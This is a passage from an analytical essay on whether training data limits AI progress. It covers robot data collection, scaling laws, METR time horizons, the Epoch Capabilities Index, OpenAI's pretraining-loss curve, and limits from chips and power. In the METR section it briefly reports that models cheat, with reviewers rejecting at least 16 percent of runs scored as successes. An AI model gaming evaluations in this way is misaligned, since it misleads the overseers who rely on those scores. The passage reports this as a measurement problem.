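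Much of the video is also unusable. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 104,000 hours from five collections and kept 50,000. They removed footage in which the hands were out of view, the estimated movements jumped around or little happened. If Figure also discards half, a usable hour costs at least $6, and 877 million usable hours would cost over $5 billion. According to Fox, Figure has initially committed $3.5 billion to AI computing, about two thirds of that amount. Figure would presumably divide its money differently if it thought data was its only serious limit.

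Simulation can generate experience without people or physical robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for walking, balance and posture that the company trained entirely in simulation, with over 200,000 environments running at once. Even at real-time speed, 200,000 environments would produce 100,000 years of experience in six months.

Simulation has not closed the data gap because simulated experience is not as good as real experience. Goldberg says simulation works well for walking and even backflips but is unreliable for handling objects. Friction and contact depend on tiny surface details that are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

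Finally, companies can collect data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, says its machines recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages, or about seven seconds of data per package. Customers pay for the sorting, so the data cost little extra. But a robot that sorts packages learns mostly about packages, and a company can't collect any data this way until its robot is good enough to sell. Goldberg's solution, which his company follows, is to combine machine learning with conventional engineering, such as software that plans movements from geometry. This is a sensible plan, because it puts robots to work sooner, and they can then collect data for harder tasks.

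| Method | Example of scale | Cost per hour | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | About 9,000 hours (largest reported by August 2025) | Operator's wage plus a robot | Fast, natural movement |
| Wearable cameras and tools | Over 1 million hours (Dyna Robotics) | At least $3 (Figure) | Motor commands and usually forces |
| Simulation | 200,000 environments at once (Figure) | Computing only | Realistic contact and friction |
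| Working robots | About 190,000 hours (Ambi Robotics) | Little beyond running the robot | Variety |

### Does more data make better robots?

Generalist said in 2025 that it had found a scaling law for robots. In its formula, the error in predicting the next movement is (K/D)^α, where D is the amount of pretraining data and K and α are constants, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. The company also reported that models with one billion parameters stopped improving while those with six or seven billion kept improving, and that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume. On the same page it said robotics was "no longer limited by data", which is hard to reconcile with a law under which more data keeps reducing the error.

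Research teams have since published more detailed results. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video, then gave each a small number of robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting human movements closely followed

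L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D).

The paper defines D as hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above 3,000 hours, which is impossible. D is presumably in thousands of hours. Even so, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then. (Rounding in the constants means that the limit could be anywhere from about 0.8 million to 18 million.)

Two later studies support the trend. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed and raised the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four increases. Success on four real-world tasks rose with each increase. Ma and colleagues expanded their data from 100 to 50,000 hours, and each multiplication of the data added a similar number of percentage points in simulated tests under unfamiliar conditions. The gains were larger when the added hours also covered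 more tasks and settings.

Dyna's results go furthest. According to topicqueue, *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the company scored 20, 28, 45 and 53 percent on 14 tasks after training on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video, and then on robot data. The score rose by an average of 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. If that continued, Goldberg's 877 million hours would bring it to about 85 percent.

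Four points from one company are a weak basis for that extrapolation. Individual skills can also appear suddenly. Dyna's robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox when trained on 100,000 hours of video or less, but it succeeded 90 percent of the time when trained on a million. Still, if the trend so far holds, a robot that reliably does whatever it is asked would need far more data than anyone has.

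The most impressive demonstration came in September 2026, when Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels in 30 homes it had never seen. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The same system without pretraining on human video succeeded in only 9 percent (Fox gives 8 percent). The scoring was strict, since a robot failed if it left one toy on the floor or a person had to step in for safety.

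The test was narrower than it sounds, though. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that Figure had already trained the robot on these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. The weaker system also started from random parameters, whereas many developers start from a model that has already learned from web images and text. Such a model would probably have done better than 9 percent. The result is strong evidence that pretraining on human video is better than no pretraining, but it doesn't show how much better than pretraining on the web.

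### Could better methods replace the data?

Some researchers expect better algorithms, or models that have already learned from ordinary video, to make most of this collection unnecessary. There is good evidence that robots now need much less data for each new task. Generalist says GEN-1, its April 2026 model, needed only about an hour of robot data per task to reach an average success rate of 99 percent, while GEN-0 averaged 64 percent. These averages match the results for just three tasks (folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums). GEN-1 had nearly twice as much pretraining data as GEN-0, but it also used new training methods, including reinforcement learning, so better algorithms may explain much of the gain.

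By August, the amount of demonstration required for a task had fallen to seconds. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, a robot succeeded an average of 59 percent of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83 percent. For some tasks, a demonstration recorded in simulation was enough to show a real robot what to do, even though the model's pretraining had included no simulated data.

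But GEN-1.5 had trained on physical data for over eight months before it could learn this quickly, and a model without that pretraining would not learn as fast. Zheng and colleagues also found that pretraining mattered when they gave a model a single robot demonstration of folding a shirt, along with 100 human ones. The model scored 0.88 after training on both 20,000 hours of human video and a small set of matching human and robot recordings, which included just four hours from robots. Without either, it failed. Human video therefore seems able to replace most robot data, but a model still needs a large amount of some kind of physical experience.

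It is less clear how much robot data developers still need. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, found that its models began to benefit from human video only as their robot data became larger and more varied. Generalist and Dyna, by contrast, pretrain without robot data. This may work because they have much more human data, or because their recordings are easier to convert into robot movements.

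Existing internet video has proved more useful than Goldberg expected when he argued that software couldn't recover finger movements from it precisely enough for robots. About four fifths of Ma and colleagues' 50,000 hours came from internet videos with estimated hand positions. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the success rate on 20 real tasks, with no training for those tasks, from 20.0 to 30.5 percent. This is a useful gain from much cheaper data, but the robot still failed more than two thirds of the time.

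Delicate tasks may require better hardware as well as more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including inserting a peg into a hole, and found that the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to 1/(P − c), where P is the error the task allows and c is a limit set by the robot system itself. If a task needs 10 times as many demonstrations as a very easy version of it, halving the gap between P and c raises that to 100 times as many. A developer whose robot is close to its limit would probably do better to buy more accurate sensors and motors than to collect that many more demonstrations.

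## Do measurements of AI capability show a data limit?

Measurements of what AI models can do have so far not shown that a shortage of data is holding back overall progress. Models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, and in 2026 OpenAI's models got better at predicting text about seven times faster than they had from 2022 to 2025. This is strong evidence that the limited stock of human text has not yet stopped progress, but much weaker evidence about which input now matters most.

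Each possible limit should leave a different pattern:

| Main limit | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The stock of human text | Progress slows as developers use up the stock |
| Computing power, because developers can turn it into new data | Progress speeds up and slows down with computing |
| Checking whether an attempt is correct | Fast progress in mathematics and programming, slow progress where checking is slow or unreliable |

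These patterns are hard to tell apart. A laboratory that runs short of text may put more effort into reinforcement learning, so capability can improve faster even as text gets scarcer. The prediction about human text has also barely been tested, because the largest disclosed training sets contain only about an eighth of the estimated stock.

### How forecasters treat data

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed comparison of data with other possible limits. It estimates the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. Training GPT-4, for comparison, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

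| Input | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the minimum time a batch of data takes to pass through a model. Because batches have to go through one after another, latency limits how large a training run can get if it must finish within nine months, no matter how many chips it uses.

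The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. That ranking depends on counting pictures and video as training data. The study put the text on the indexed web at 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times the largest training set then known. Training on 30 times the data with 30 times the parameters takes 900 times the compute, so the largest run on text alone would be about 8 × 10^28 operations. Without pictures and video, data would therefore run short before power.

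To get past that point, the study added 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which come to about 440 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second of video. The top of its range needs more generous assumptions: that a stock of 6 quadrillion text and image tokens doubles by 2030, that filtering keeps a fifth of them, and that models train on the remainder ten times. The study acknowledged that there was too little research to know whether training on images and video improves a model's language abilities.

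The study left synthetic data out of its estimates. Its rough calculation suggested that generating enough synthetic data would double the compute needed for a training run. At the fourfold yearly growth in compute that the study assumed, this would be a delay of only six months, so whether data limits progress depends heavily on whether training on synthetic data works.

Its 2025 successor, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also covers data and forecasts that growth will continue to 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons for a change of pace, and doesn't include a shortage of data.

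*AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario, treats data as something a company can get with money and computing power. Its fictional leading company generates huge amounts of synthetic data and spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks.

Many other forecasts leave out data entirely. They plot capability against time and extend the line, which assumes that developers will keep finding data as successfully as they have so far. Epoch AI also divides past gains between more training compute and better software, where "better software" means anything that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. That would include a cleaner training set, so this method can't separate better data from better algorithms.

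### METR's time horizons

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

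P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the chance of success on a task, t is the time a person needs to do it, h is the time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

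Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which is slightly under fourfold growth a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit for the period after 2023 as a doubling every 129 days (95 percent interval 104 to 158), which is about sevenfold growth a year (fivefold to elevenfold).

Individual measurements are much less certain. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for some of them it had estimated rather than measured how long people would take. Models also cheat, and Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes.

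In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

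This gives a rough test of the simple trend forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring the longest horizon to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20 percent chance to anything above 40 hours, about a working week. The comparison isn't exact because the old and new task sets differ, but a prediction that a data shortage would keep horizons below the trend in 2026 would have been wrong.

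### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers. The basic formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test.

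Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began growing 40 percent faster that October. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that Epoch AI has more recently put the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year. These figures imply a rate of roughly 9 points a year before April 2024.

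Later scores don't suggest a slowdown, though they are imprecise. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about five months of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a later score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra.

The claim that progress nearly doubled also depends on the scale. With k set to 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73 percent, at two units 88 percent and at three units 95 percent, but each unit may not represent the same amount of useful ability. Both measures also rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which developers train their models to solve, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

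### What acceleration can rule out

Even allowing for these problems, the measurements are difficult to reconcile with a hard limit on data. Models' scores rose faster for at least two years, when they should have flattened if the models had run out of anything useful to learn from.

But data could still be the binding constraint, meaning the input that would add most to progress per extra dollar. A company whose sales double every year may be short of one part, and would grow faster with more of it. Measurements of overall growth can't show whether there is such a shortage.

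Capability measurements can't show what caused the acceleration either. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. This training produces graded attempts at problems, a new kind of data that developers create mostly with computing power. But reasoning models also write much longer answers, so some of their gains come from using more compute for each answer. Better algorithms and bigger budgets would also raise the scores.

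Progress in AI capability sped up while growth in chip supply slowed, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the idea that capability follows compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023.

Most of Anthropic's recent training runs have been much smaller than the historical trend would predict. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is at most five times as much as GPT-4 took. If training runs had grown from GPT-4's size at the historical rate of 4.4-fold a year, they would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 operations by 2026.

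McCandlish's figure is also the best evidence of how much text Anthropic needs. A training run of 10^26 operations needs 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 41 trillion at five times that ratio, which is about 14 percent of the effective stock. Anthropic may have trained on more text than this formula gives, but it probably reached the frontier in 2026 without coming close to using up the web.

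### OpenAI's pretraining curve

Capability scores reflect both pretraining and everything developers do afterwards, but a shortage of text should show up first in pretraining. Laboratories had kept their pretraining results secret until Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

The figures are for log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in the Chinchilla law. A lower figure means better predictions.

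Anthropic has scored some of the same models on its own version of the capabilities index. The table combines figures from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026). The middle column converts each loss into the geometric average probability the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Anthropic's capability score |
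|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 41% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 41% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 42% | 137 |
| First model with "groundbreaking" results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | Not given |

OpenAI's pretraining stalled for a while. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. This fits what people were saying at the time. In December 2024, when Ilya Sutskever declared "peak data", Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* observed that laboratories had spent a year releasing strong smaller models instead of dramatically better large ones.

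*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

This makes it less likely that a lack of text caused the stall. The web didn't grow much in 2026, so if OpenAI had already used all the text worth using, it must have found a substitute, such as much better synthetic data. A shortage of chips explains the sequence more simply, because chips did become more plentiful. Better training methods could explain it too.

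The Chinchilla law gives a very rough estimate of how much extra text the improvement would have required. With the 2024 constants, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.178. If all of the loss were avoidable, reducing it from 0.90 to 0.76 would take 2.6 times the compute and 1.6 times the text. If 0.5 were unavoidable, the same reduction would take 11 times the compute and about three times the text. The constants come from other text and other models, but the calculation shows that OpenAI could plausibly have made this gain with a few times more data of the usual kind.

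The curve may be misleading. Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI measured all 13 models on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase. If newer models trained on more code, they would predict that sample better without necessarily predicting other text better. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

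Some evidence supports trusting the curve. Ivanov measured the perplexity of open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and got much the same results with each. The losses of Anthropic's models have also kept falling. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 had a sharply lower loss and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

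### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI published its curve to support a proposal for limiting AI development. Under the proposal, quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on limits defined by perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, and expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70.

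Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's curve, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. In the table, for example, GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

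Laboratories might also be able to game such a limit, because a model's loss depends on how its developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If a model splits the same text into 30 percent more tokens, its loss falls from 0.76 to 0.58 even though it predicts the text no better. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per byte. Ivanov's example is harder to fix. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

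For data, the dispute is about how much progress depends on pretraining. If Pachocki is right, the text, code and compute used in pretraining matter most. The more later training contributes, the more progress depends on tasks and graders.

Ivanov has the best estimate of how much progress comes from better prediction of text. He fitted the Epoch index scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (35 to 75 percent) came from something other than better text prediction.

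That half isn't all reinforcement learning. Some open developers train on answers copied from stronger closed models, so part of their progress may come from data that other companies paid to create. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed laboratories. The balance also seems to change over time. Nearly all of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025 came from training done after pretraining, but its pretraining improved rapidly in 2026. Kaplan's objection to using perplexity alone as a limit is convincing, but it doesn't show that pretraining has stopped mattering.

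### Is progress uneven in the way checking predicts?

METR's latest update fits the idea that AI progress is slower where work is hard to check. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in its own data, according to Faisal.

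These results show that models are worse at open-ended work. The checking hypothesis also predicts that they improve more slowly at it, and the evidence for that is mixed. METR found that time horizons in other fields differed in length but grew at similar exponential rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with results from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam reports that the gap is growing.

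The comparison is a reason not to treat time horizons as forecasts of what AI can do in an office. But the gap has causes besides checking. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a company's real work requires knowledge of its code and plans that a new employee would also lack.

Checking doesn't explain all of the unevenness either, because scores also differ between mathematics and software engineering, which both have good graders. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. Six points is about four months of frontier progress, so a laboratory's priorities seem to matter too.

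### How OpenAI and METR explain progress

OpenAI emphasises better methods in explaining progress. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. METR found that capability scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence.

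Neither account credits a new supply of human writing. But both are weak evidence about data, because laboratories keep their training sets secret and have good commercial reasons to talk about their research instead.

### Chips, power and money

The evidence is stronger for a shortage of computing power than for a shortage of data. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the output that users pay for, seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. A lab with more chips could serve more customers, run more experiments or do more reinforcement learning.

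Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that. Anthropic could easily have paid for much larger ones, so it must have had better uses for the chips. One likely reason to keep models small is that smaller models are cheaper to run for each user request.

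Growth at this speed can't last long. Anthropic is spending almost $40 billion a year on computing, and that rate is quadrupling every year. At that pace it would reach about $640 billion a year by autumn 2028, and investors would have to believe revenue would follow.

The supply of chips would become a limit at about the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20 and 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and new capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year. If all three expanded their computing fourfold a year, they would need the world's entire supply by about 2028. They could delay this by using chips more efficiently. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, although computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

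Power supply takes longer to expand. The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 6 gigawatts, roughly 200 times as much as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that all AI data centres in the United States have a baseline capacity of 5 gigawatts, split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. But Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a large run to cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips, and thought companies could build it within three to five years. Power is therefore less of a limit for companies that plan ahead.

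The supply of text would also last longer if training compute grew more slowly. If compute grew only as fast as the supply of chips, training sets would grow about 1.6-fold a year under the square-root rule. At that rate, the largest disclosed training set would grow from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in 2026 to the effective stock of 300 trillion in about 2031, two years later than at the historical pace.
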